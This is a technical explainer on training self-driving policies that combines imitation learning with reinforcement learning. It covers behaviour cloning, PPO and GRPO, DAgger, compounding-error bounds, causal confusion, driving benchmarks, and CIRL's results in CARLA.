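# Combining reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations to train driving policies

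## Demonstrations, rewards and the shift between training and driving

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a car observes, such as camera images, speed and route, into a planned path or a control command. Developers usually begin with imitation learning, which trains the policy to reproduce demonstrations (recorded driving by a human or an expert program). Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives by trial and error, mostly in simulation. Training adjusts the policy to maximise a numerical reward, with points for safe progress and penalties for collisions. Human demonstrations show how people normally drive, which a collision penalty conveys very little about, but they contain no explicit information about what makes a manoeuvre dangerous.

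ALVINN, one of the earliest learned driving policies, showed the weakness of copying alone. It was a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted Chevrolet van from a 30-by-32-pixel image, after about five minutes of training on a person's steering. Because the person kept to the middle of the road, the training data contained no examples of recovering from a bad position, as Pomerleau pointed out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. If the van drifts half a metre to the right, the camera view no longer resembles anything in the training data, the steering becomes less reliable, and the van may drift further, into views even less like those in the data. Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 m to one side or pointed up to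 6° off course, and paired each with a corrected steering direction.

### Copying an expert and collecting reward

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning: supervised prediction of the expert's action in each recorded situation. In the notation of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

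$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big).$$

$N$ is the number of recorded examples, $o_i$ is what the car observed in example $i$, and $y_i$ is what the expert did, either an action or a path over the next few seconds. The policy is a network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is its output for the same observation. The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between this output and $y_i$. For steering angles or path points, it is often the squared difference. For a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, it is small when the expert's action gets a high probability.

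Reinforcement learning maximises the expected discounted reward, which Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, define as a sum over time steps. Written out term by term, it is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the car and its surroundings at time step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the policy takes, and $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking it. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At ten decisions a second and $\gamma=0.99$, a crash ten seconds from now counts about 37% as much as a crash now. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over drives in which the policy $\pi$ chooses the actions.

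That subscript is the most important part of the two formulas, because the cloning loss averages over situations that the expert reached, whereas the expected reward averages over situations that the policy brings about. Training or testing is open loop if the policy's output has no effect on what comes next, as with a fixed set of recordings, and closed loop if the policy's actions determine what it observes next. Behaviour cloning normally runs open loop, but every real drive is closed loop. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the result as a mismatch of objectives, in which training minimises imitation error under the expert's supervision but the car's performance depends on reward over a long stretch of its own driving. The NVIDIA survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* stresses that closed-loop training takes a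 lot of computation for camera-based policies, because the simulator must render new images after every action.

### From rewards to policy updates

The total reward for a drive does not show which of its hundreds of decisions earned it. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates a value function, which is the discounted reward to expect from a state onwards, $V(s)$, or after a particular action in that state, $Q(s,a)$. The difference $A=Q-V$ is the advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. When a car is closing fast on a stopped lorry, hard braking has a positive advantage long before any collision penalty arrives, because the critic's estimate already includes the likely crash.

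Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which turns advantages into cautious changes of the policy. The algorithm lets the current policy act for a fixed number of steps, estimates the advantage $A_t$ of each action with the help of a critic, and then makes several passes over that batch to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

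The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, for example, the objective stops increasing once a good action becomes more than 1.2 times as likely in one round, or a bad one less than 0.8 times as likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping did worse than random, averaging −0.39.

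GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for language models that solve mathematics problems, where a critic about as large as the model itself is a heavy burden. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same input, each output $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

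the distance from the group's average in standard deviations. In driving, the outputs can be candidate paths for one scene. If two of four paths leave the road and score 0 while the others score 1, the advantages are −1 and +1. If all four score the same, the rewards give no reason to prefer any of them. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy. When that reference is the policy that imitation produced, the demonstrations go on restraining the updates.

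### Policy-induced shift and novel conditions

Covariate shift is any difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it encounters when driving. It has two separate causes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the other.

Policy-induced shift occurs when the policy's own small errors carry the car into situations that the expert never entered. The drifting van is one case. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe another in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a policy that receives its previous action as an input can predict the expert's recorded actions very well by repeating it. When it brakes once by mistake, the mistake becomes part of the next input and the policy brakes again. This growth of small mistakes is called compounding error, and in the worst case the total error grows with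 the square of the length of the drive.

Current systems show the effect too. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined garage, an end-to-end model that plans directly from sensor input, at junctions in a photorealistic simulator. When the model planned from the recorded driver's positions, its planned location two seconds ahead fell outside a 1 m corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames. When it drove the car and planned from its own positions, the share rose to 12%. The model evidently could plan these turns, but it planned them worse from positions it had reached itself.

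A novel condition is a road, object, behaviour or kind of weather that was absent from training, regardless of how the policy drives. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side, and it drove that road without trouble. In the opposite direction it swerved from side to side, because the network had come to rely on the ditch to decide where to steer, and the ditch was now on the left. Steering more accurately beforehand would not have changed which side the ditch was on. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, also reported that a typical four-minute training run contained few if any passing cars, and that such rare situations could make the driving erratic.

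A useful test is to imagine the expert driving up to the moment of failure. The condition is novel if the expert would have met the same situation, and the shift is policy-induced if only the policy's earlier mistakes could have led there. Real failures often mix the two, since an unfamiliar obstacle can cause the first error and the car's resulting bad position can cause later ones. A count of collisions cannot separate these causes. The distinction also shows a limit of reinforcement learning. Trial and error in closed loop gives a policy direct experience of its own mistakes, but it prepares the policy for a novel condition, such as a fallen tree, only if the simulator includes it.

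### Three ways to combine the signals

The most common approach is to first train a policy to drive by imitating demonstrations, then refine it with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. This avoids the long early period of trial and error in which a random policy would mostly crash. The risk is that reward-driven updates degrade the driving skills learned through imitation, which is one reason for penalties like the one in GRPO.

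Demonstrations can also remain in the objective throughout. Lu and colleagues maximise

$$J(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation against reward. In well-recorded situations both terms guide the policy. In situations far from the recordings, the reward does most of the work. It can stay simple, because imitation takes care of the driving conventions that nobody knows how to write down as a formula.

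In the third approach, an expert labels situations that the learner reaches. The classic method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for each state it visited, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. This is closed-loop training, but the learner receives no reward. Human experts find the labelling hard because they must give quick, precise commands for a car that does not respond to them. Researchers therefore often use a stronger policy, the teacher, whose actions the student learns to match. The teacher can itself be trained with reinforcement learning. It may also use privileged input, which is exact simulator information, such as the position of every vehicle, that a camera-based car would not have.

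### Where researchers test policies

CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017) is an open-source simulator in which a policy drives in closed loop through artificial towns with adjustable sensors and weather. Researchers can withhold a whole town from training to test directly how a policy handles one new condition. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) used Town 1 for training and Town 2, which has a different visual style, for testing. CARLA's images come from a game engine, and Gao and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its few scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

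In log replay, the policy controls its own car in a real recorded scene, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Their behaviour is human, but they cannot react to the policy. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it. Lu and colleagues kept their test segments to ten seconds partly to limit such divergence.

nuPlan, a benchmark by Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, holds 1,282 hours of driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. It offers an open-loop test, a closed-loop test with log replay, and a closed-loop test in which other vehicles adjust their speed by a simple car-following rule while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. Its data exclude heavy rain and night driving.

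In NAVSIM, a policy receives real camera images from one moment and outputs a four-second plan. The benchmark simulates the plan without letting the policy revise it, then scores its safety, comfort and progress. A second version adds images rendered in advance at nearby positions to test how well the policy recovers, but the policy still never receives images that result from its own plan.

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, provides closed-loop driving with realistic images. Each action moves the simulated car, and the simulator renders what the cameras would see from the new position. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes a public challenge on AlpaSim with thousands of private scenes from ten countries, in which policies should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds.

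### What the scores measure

Collision rate is the share of test drives that contain a collision, sometimes counting only collisions that are the policy's fault. A car that never moves would rarely collide, so researchers also report route progress, the distance covered along the route, often as a fraction of what the human driver covered. Success rate is stricter. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, it is the fraction the policy completes without any infraction.

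The driving score combines these concerns by multiplying the percentage of each route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averaging over routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the factor is 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, so a policy that finishes the route but does both scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. Protocols differ in how they treat slow driving. The same model, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under another, which makes comparisons between papers unreliable.

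Displacement error is the average distance between the planned positions and the recorded driver's positions at the same moments. It is easy to compute and close to what cloning minimises, but every metre of error counts equally. KE:SAI gives an example in which the recorded driver travels at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h falls 8.3 m further behind the recording every second and has an average error of 18.75 m. A plan that keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road, has an average error of 0.90 m.

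The same problem appears across real systems. Wang and colleagues compared displacement error with closed-loop driving score for seven methods and found a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. Seven methods are too few to distinguish this result from no relation. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's score was a much better predictor of closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight methods.

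A benchmark can rank models accurately even when all of them drive poorly. Gao and colleagues tested four released models, whose plans succeeded on 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM, on turns in three closed-loop simulators. The models passed between 9% and 68% of these turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the passing rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed at least 88%. NAVSIM's original frames all lie on the human driver's path, and its rendered views lie near it, so a model never has to plan from a position that its own earlier errors led to.

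## Behaviour cloning and why its errors compound

A policy can drive far worse than we would expect from its error rate on recordings, because it has to plan from positions its own errors led to. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved an upper limit on how much these errors can worsen its driving. Much of the later theory of imitation learning concerns how to get below that limit, or whether it applies at all.

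### The quadratic bound

A drive has a horizon of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every tenth of a second the car is off the road. In this section, $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a drive under policy $\pi$, so lower is better. The expert $\pi^*$ always takes the same action in the same situation. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with the expert at decision $t$, given that the expert has driven the car up to that point. The average of $\epsilon_t$ over the drive is $\epsilon$, the error rate that an open-loop test would measure.

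Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation that the expert would also have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at decision $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that mistake the car may be somewhere the training data never covered, and the open-loop error rate gives no information about what the policy does there. In the worst case it pays the full cost at decision $t$ and at every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ costly decisions. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up over the drive gives

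$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\ =\ T^2\epsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of opportunities for a first mistake, and the other from how long its consequences can last.

With 100 decisions (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second) and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is $100^2\times 0.001=10$ costly decisions. If each mistake affected only one decision, the expected number would be 0.1. Doubling the drive to 200 decisions raises the bound to 40. The bound is a worst case in which all the errors fall on the first decision. That decision would then go wrong 10% of the time and make all 100 decisions costly. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the middle sum is about 5. Ross and Bagnell constructed an imitation problem in which the number of costly decisions grows with the square of the total number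 of decisions, so the bound cannot improve without further assumptions.

### DAgger and the recovery factor

One such assumption is that a good driver could recover from the policy's mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, which relies on this assumption. The first round is ordinary cloning, and from the second round on, the expert labels the policy's own drives. In some versions, the expert also makes some of the decisions during these drives, and its share shrinks from round to round. Each round trains a new policy on the examples from all rounds so far, and DAgger returns the policy that performs best in validation, which may not be the last.

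The proof behind it compares hybrid drives, in which the policy makes the first $t$ decisions and the expert makes the rest. Moving the handover from $t-1$ to $t$ changes who makes a single decision. If the two would have chosen the same action, the cost stays the same. If not, the cost rises by at most $u$, the recovery factor, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert drives from then on. Going from a drive made entirely by the expert to one made entirely by the policy takes $T$ such changes, so

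$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ u\,T\,\epsilon',$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the rate of disagreement in the situations that the policy itself reaches. In the example of 100 decisions and a 0.1% error rate, the bound is $0.1u$. If the expert could repair any single mistake at the cost of five decisions, that would be 0.5 instead of 10. If a mistake can be beyond repair, as when the car pulls out in front of a lorry, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the bound is again 10.

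The comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it should, because $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ measure different things. A low $\epsilon'$ requires the policy to match the expert in awkward positions as well as ordinary ones, and a simple model may fail at this. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, DAgger is guaranteed to have produced at least one policy that satisfies the bound up to a constant, with $\epsilon'$ replaced by the error of the best single policy on all the data collected. This guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), a condition that deep networks do not meet.

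Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. A linear controller learned from a person's demonstrations to steer using a 25-by-19-pixel image, with about 1,000 examples per lap. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall at all after fifteen. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get over one from right beside it.

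The same gap exists in current driving data. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026), which presents one of several recent driving systems built on DAgger, found that collisions accounted for roughly 80% of the Bench2Drive routes failed by SimLingo, a camera-based model. Near-collisions were common when SimLingo drove but rare in the expert data it had trained on.

### When the horizon penalty disappears

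The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate per decision and doesn't predict how low that rate will be after a given amount of training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under some conditions, this rate falls fast enough to cancel the penalty for long drives.

Their analysis concerns cloning with the log loss, which penalises the policy by $\log\frac{1}{p}$ when it gives probability $p$ to the expert's action. Added up over a drive, these penalties measure how probable the policy makes the entire recorded sequence of actions. Training therefore controls the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the drive. That chance is the same whether the expert or the policy is at the wheel, since both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. A policy that would match the expert throughout 99% of recorded drives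 also drives 99% of its own drives exactly as the expert would, and the shift in situations costs nothing extra. With $n$ demonstrated drives, the expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$R$ is the largest total reward that a drive can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The horizon $T$ does not appear in the formula. Suppose the only reward is 1 for arriving, there are a million candidate policies, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Then 14,000 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to 0.01, whether a drive lasts ten seconds or ten minutes. If every decision can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$.

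This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, in which $T\epsilon$ caps the chance of making any mistake during the drive and the second $T$ is the resulting loss. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly, using a bound that depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length. They also proved that no algorithm, even one that queries the expert during training as DAgger does, can guarantee slower than linear growth across all problems of this kind.

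The result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that one of the candidate policies matches it exactly, and that the policy uses the same weights at every time step. Removing the dependence on the horizon altogether also requires the total reward to stay within a fixed range. Driving policies normally do use the same weights throughout. With separate weights for each step, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger regains its advantage. The assumption of a deterministic expert is doubtful for human drivers, who do not always respond to the same scene in the same way. For such experts, and with rewards at every decision, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$. An exact match is impossible when the expert's actions depend on privileged input that the policy lacks. For example, if the expert brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van, no camera-based policy can reproduce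 its actions exactly.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with demonstrations from experts trained by reinforcement learning. As they lengthened the task, the gap between the cloned policy and the expert stayed the same or shrank slightly relative to the total reward. They acknowledge that cloning is often unstable in practice and that their theory may leave out the reasons, such as an imperfect match between the expert and the policy class.

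### Continuous steering and exponential errors

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that the guarantee relies on matching the expert exactly. This is feasible when actions are discrete, such as words or chess moves. But a steering angle is a real number, and a learned policy will almost never output exactly the expert's 3.1742°. If any difference counts as an error, the policy is wrong at nearly every step, so the important question is how these small differences develop.

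Errors can compound exponentially even in a stable system. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the effects of any disturbance fade exponentially fast, both when nobody acts and when the expert does. They also assume that the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and that the learner has only the recordings and does not know the dynamics. They then construct problems in which every smooth, deterministic policy that acts on the current state alone makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help. The result applies to both cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without further trials.

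The proof considers two possible environments, each with its own dynamics and its own expert. There are too few recordings to tell which environment is the real one. Each expert's corrections keep its own environment stable but would destabilise the other. Making no corrections would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert. A policy that imitates well must apply some pattern of corrections, and in one of the two environments these amplify small deviations at a constant rate per step.

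In simulations of such a system, ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, had smaller errors. Action chunking, which executes four or eight predicted actions before observing the state again, reduced them further. But in the long run, taking random actions or no action gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies, which shows how unfavourable the constructed system is.

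Plain cloning also works if the expert stabilises the system and its demonstrations cover the area around its path densely enough. Pomerleau shifted and rotated images for ALVINN to widen coverage in a similar way. But if the dynamics can be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth. The remaining options are to ask the expert for more advice or to let the policy try actions itself, as reinforcement learning does.

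Neither theory settles how errors grow in a real car. The walking robot in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, and its results did not worsen with episode length, so exponential growth is a worst case and not the usual one. Many driving policies also differ from the simplest policies in the negative result because they output a path several seconds long, which resembles action chunking. However, a car that replans every 0.1 seconds uses only the first part of each path and probably gets less of the benefit. All these bounds assume that the policy is tested on the same kinds of roads and traffic that the expert drove in, so they describe policy-induced shift but don't cover novel conditions.

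### Behaviour cloning in CARLA, 2019

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) tested cloning in conditions closer to city traffic. CARLA's original benchmark counted a drive as a success if the car reached its goal, even if it hit something on the way. The paper's replacement, NoCrash, ends the drive as a failure if the car collides with more than a fixed force or runs out of time. Running a red light does not end the drive. The three tasks are driving in an empty town, in regular traffic, and in dense traffic with many pedestrians, and each has 25 routes. The policies trained in one town with 2.9 km of road and four kinds of weather, and the tests added a second town with 1.4 km of road and two new kinds of weather.

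The demonstrations came from an expert program that had privileged input, obeyed the traffic rules and did not crash, so the policy could not have copied its mistakes from the demonstrations. Codevilla and colleagues recorded more than 400 hours of the expert's driving and kept 100 after filtering, but trained on 10 by default. Their policy, CILRS, received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "take the next right". It outperformed the earlier modular and reinforcement-learning systems in their comparison, in both the training town and the new one. No method handled dense traffic reliably in any condition.

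More data helped less than expected. The gains diminished beyond a certain number of demonstrations, and performance could fall in unseen environments, such as a new town. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to the composition of driving data. Most of it consists of a few simple behaviours, such as following a lane, so additional hours add examples of these faster than examples of reactions to rare events.

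Performance also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Comparing two driving methods using a single run of each can therefore reflect luck as much as method, which is relevant to many results in this field.

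### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

CILRS also tended to stop too often and have difficulty starting again. In the recordings, a car that is stationary, for example at a red light, is usually still stationary a moment later. Zero speed therefore predicts "do not accelerate" very well, and the policy can rely on it instead of the colour of the light. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

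This is an instance of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the problem and proposed a remedy, but tested it only in simplified artificial settings. Recordings of a competent driver are often not enough to distinguish a cause from something that accompanies it, because the two nearly always occur together. The loss is therefore low whichever one the policy uses. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe causally confused policies as having low error in open loop but performing poorly in closed loop. According to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced NAVSIM's second version, open-loop tests miss both compounding errors and causal confusion.

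In the copycat problem, the misleading cue is the policy's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied policies that receive several past observations, from which the last action is easy to infer. In driving, the cue is usually the car's speed. Recordings consist mostly of steady driving, so the speed usually changes little from one second to the next. A policy that extrapolates the current speed is almost right on nearly every frame, but badly wrong on the few in which the car ahead is slowing down. It then brakes late, and at 20 m/s a one-second delay uses up 20 m of the gap.

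Removing the speed input is a poor solution, because a policy given only a single image needs it to determine how hard to brake and when to stop accelerating. CILRS kept the input and also trained the network to predict the speed from the image. This made the image-processing layers more likely to represent what determines a suitable speed, such as free space, bends and traffic lights, but the inertia problem remained.

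Researchers disagree on whether causal confusion is a separate problem. Spencer and colleagues attributed such failures to covariate shift driven by feedback, as when a policy brakes because it has just braked. Both accounts apply to a car that hesitates when a traffic light turns green. The recordings contain many similar moments, so the first hesitation involves no shift and is an ordinary error caused by the wrong cue, the car's speed of zero. Three seconds later, the car is still standing at the green light with an empty road ahead. The expert would have left by then, so the policy has created a new situation in which the speed input is still zero.

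*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats the inertia and copycat problems as one unsolved family. Each problem in the family has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy is to query the expert online, as DAgger does, but this is resource-intensive.

Target points, which are positions on the intended route used to guide the policy, can mislead it in a similar way. Steering towards them is easier than interpreting the camera image, and a policy with target-point bias follows them even when they lie off the road. *LEAD* (2025) found that the bias persisted despite earlier countermeasures, and traced it to route information that was too sparse and poorly integrated into the network.

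### Imitation alone in late 2026

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) describes how well cloning can work when training is designed with these shortcuts in mind. The policy has 68 million parameters. Its only inputs are the current front-camera image, one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. It was trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings of human driving, roughly 1,650 from NVIDIA's Physical AI dataset, 124 from nuPlan and 7 from AlpaSim's training scenes. It used no reinforcement learning or closed-loop training.

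KE:SAI introduces the two problematic inputs, speed and target points, late and one at a time. In the first stage the network learns only perception, by marking roads and objects on an overhead map of its surroundings. In the second it learns to plan a path using the speed but no target points. At a fork it must choose a branch from the scene alone, although the recorded driver could have taken either. A loss based on average error would favour a path between the two, so KE:SAI uses a diffusion planner, which can represent both branches and commit to one. In the third stage the perception layers stay fixed and the planner learns to follow target points. Training hides each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the examples ($0.91^3$) contain none, and the planner must still rely on the camera. With the same amount of computation, this order worked better than giving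 the planner target points from the start.

The earlier camera image provides information about motion, which a single image lacks. Without it, the policy could judge the dynamics of the scene only from its own speed. However, a second image also makes that speed easier to infer, which is how the copycat problem arises, so the extra frame is safer to add once the network has learned to interpret the scene.

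Training took less than a day on a single machine with eight H100 processors. In AlpaSim's closed-loop tests, the policy outperformed Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's much larger vision-language-action models (driving policies built on models pretrained on images and text). Alpamayo 1 trained on 80,000 hours of selected driving, more than 40 times as much as the KE:SAI policy. With one set of weights, the KE:SAI policy also roughly matched the best published imitation-only policies on each of six benchmarks, though this comparison excludes policies refined in closed loop. KE:SAI has a stake in AlpaSim because it runs the public challenge there with NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, according to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026). But the code, weights, training data and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failed ones, are public, so other groups can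 check the result.

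## Starting reinforcement learning from demonstrations (CIRL)

Reinforcement learning can train a policy to recover from its own errors, but a policy that starts with random weights learns little because its actions rarely earn a reward. The simplest solution is to start from a cloned policy.

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, takes three seconds to get through a turn, and receives a reward only at the end, if all 30 decisions were acceptable. If random commands are acceptable half the time, the chance of success is $0.5^{30}$, or about one in a billion. A cloned policy that is right 99% of the time succeeds in 74% of attempts ($0.99^{30}$). Over a 30-second route with 300 decisions, the random policy's chance falls to about $10^{-90}$, while the cloned policy still succeeds 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning can use the rewards from those successes to make the actions that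 led to them more likely. The real odds are less extreme, because a car can often correct a small steering error at the next decision.

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) found that a simulated robot hand exploring at random never succeeded at hammering a nail, opening a door or moving an object to a target when the only reward was for completing the task. Designers can add rewards for intermediate progress, but these take careful tuning and do not always suffice. For example, the reinforcement-learning baseline that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with CARLA had a reward with five terms, including one for distance covered towards the goal. After 10 million simulation steps, or about 12 days of driving, it completed 14% of the navigation routes in the town where it was trained. Much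 larger amounts of simulated self-play can make demonstrations unnecessary, but most researchers at the time could not run that much simulation.

### Cloning first, then DDPG

*CIRL* (controllable imitative reinforcement learning; Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) trains a driving network first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. The network receives a front-camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs steering, acceleration and braking. A shared part of the network processes the inputs, and four separate branches produce the outputs for following the lane, going straight, turning left and turning right. The command selects the branch, because the same view of a junction can call for opposite steering. In the first stage, the network learns from 14 hours of human driving in CARLA by minimising the squared error of its three outputs.

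The second stage copies these weights into the actor, which is the usual name for the policy network in methods that also train a critic. It then continues with DDPG, or deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. Each step of driving goes into a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws random batches. For a step in which the car observed $o$, took action $a$, received reward $r$ and then observed $o'$, the critic's estimate $Q(o,a)$ should match

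$$r+\gamma\,Q'\big(o',\pi'(o')\big).$$

$Q'$ and $\pi'$ are older copies of the critic and the actor, used to keep the target from changing with every update. Training then adjusts the actor's weights to shift its action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If steering slightly further left would raise $Q$, the actor learns to do so. Random noise added to the actions provides exploration. Because the policy can already drive, most of this exploration happens on the road.

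The reward at each step is the sum of five terms:

- **Steering:** −15 for steering against a commanded turn, and −20 for a steering value above 0.2 in either direction when the command is to go straight.
- **Speed:** one point per km/h, up to 25 when following the lane and 35 when going straight. In turns, the reward rises to 20 points at 20 km/h and then falls again, so 30 km/h earns only 10.
- **Collision:** −100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, and −50 for hitting anything else.
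- **Sidewalk:** −100 for overlapping it.
- **Opposite lane:** −100 for overlapping it.

On a task with a single turn in an unfamiliar town, CIRL succeeded in 71% of drives. Without the speed term in the reward, the success rate fell to 20%, because a car can then avoid every penalty by standing still. Without the penalties for collisions and for leaving the lane, it fell to 31%. With a discount factor of 0.9, at ten steps a second, a crash five seconds ahead counts only 0.5% as much as a crash now.

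### Results in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

CIRL's reinforcement learning took 300,000 simulation steps, or roughly 12 hours of driving. Liang and colleagues compared it with the two learned baselines from the original CARLA benchmark. All methods trained in Town 1. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the goal in time, listed as imitation alone / reinforcement learning alone / CIRL.

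| Task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95 / 89 / 98 | 98 / 86 / 100 | 97 / 74 / 100 | 80 / 68 / 98 |
| One turn | 89 / 34 / 97 | 90 / 16 / 94 | 59 / 12 / 71 | 48 / 20 / 82 |
| Navigation | 86 / 14 / 93 | 84 / 2 / 86 | 40 / 3 / 53 | 44 / 6 / 68 |
| Navigation in traffic | 83 / 7 / 82 | 82 / 2 / 80 | 38 / 2 / 41 | 42 / 4 / 62 |

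CIRL far outperformed reinforcement learning alone on every task except driving on a straight road. Compared with imitation alone, it gained seven or eight points on turns and navigation in the training conditions, but nothing in traffic. New weather alone changed little. The large gains were in generalisation, especially to the new town with new weather, where CIRL led by 34 points on one turn, 24 on navigation and 20 in traffic. In the new town with familiar weather, its lead in traffic was only three points, a difference of a few drives at most.

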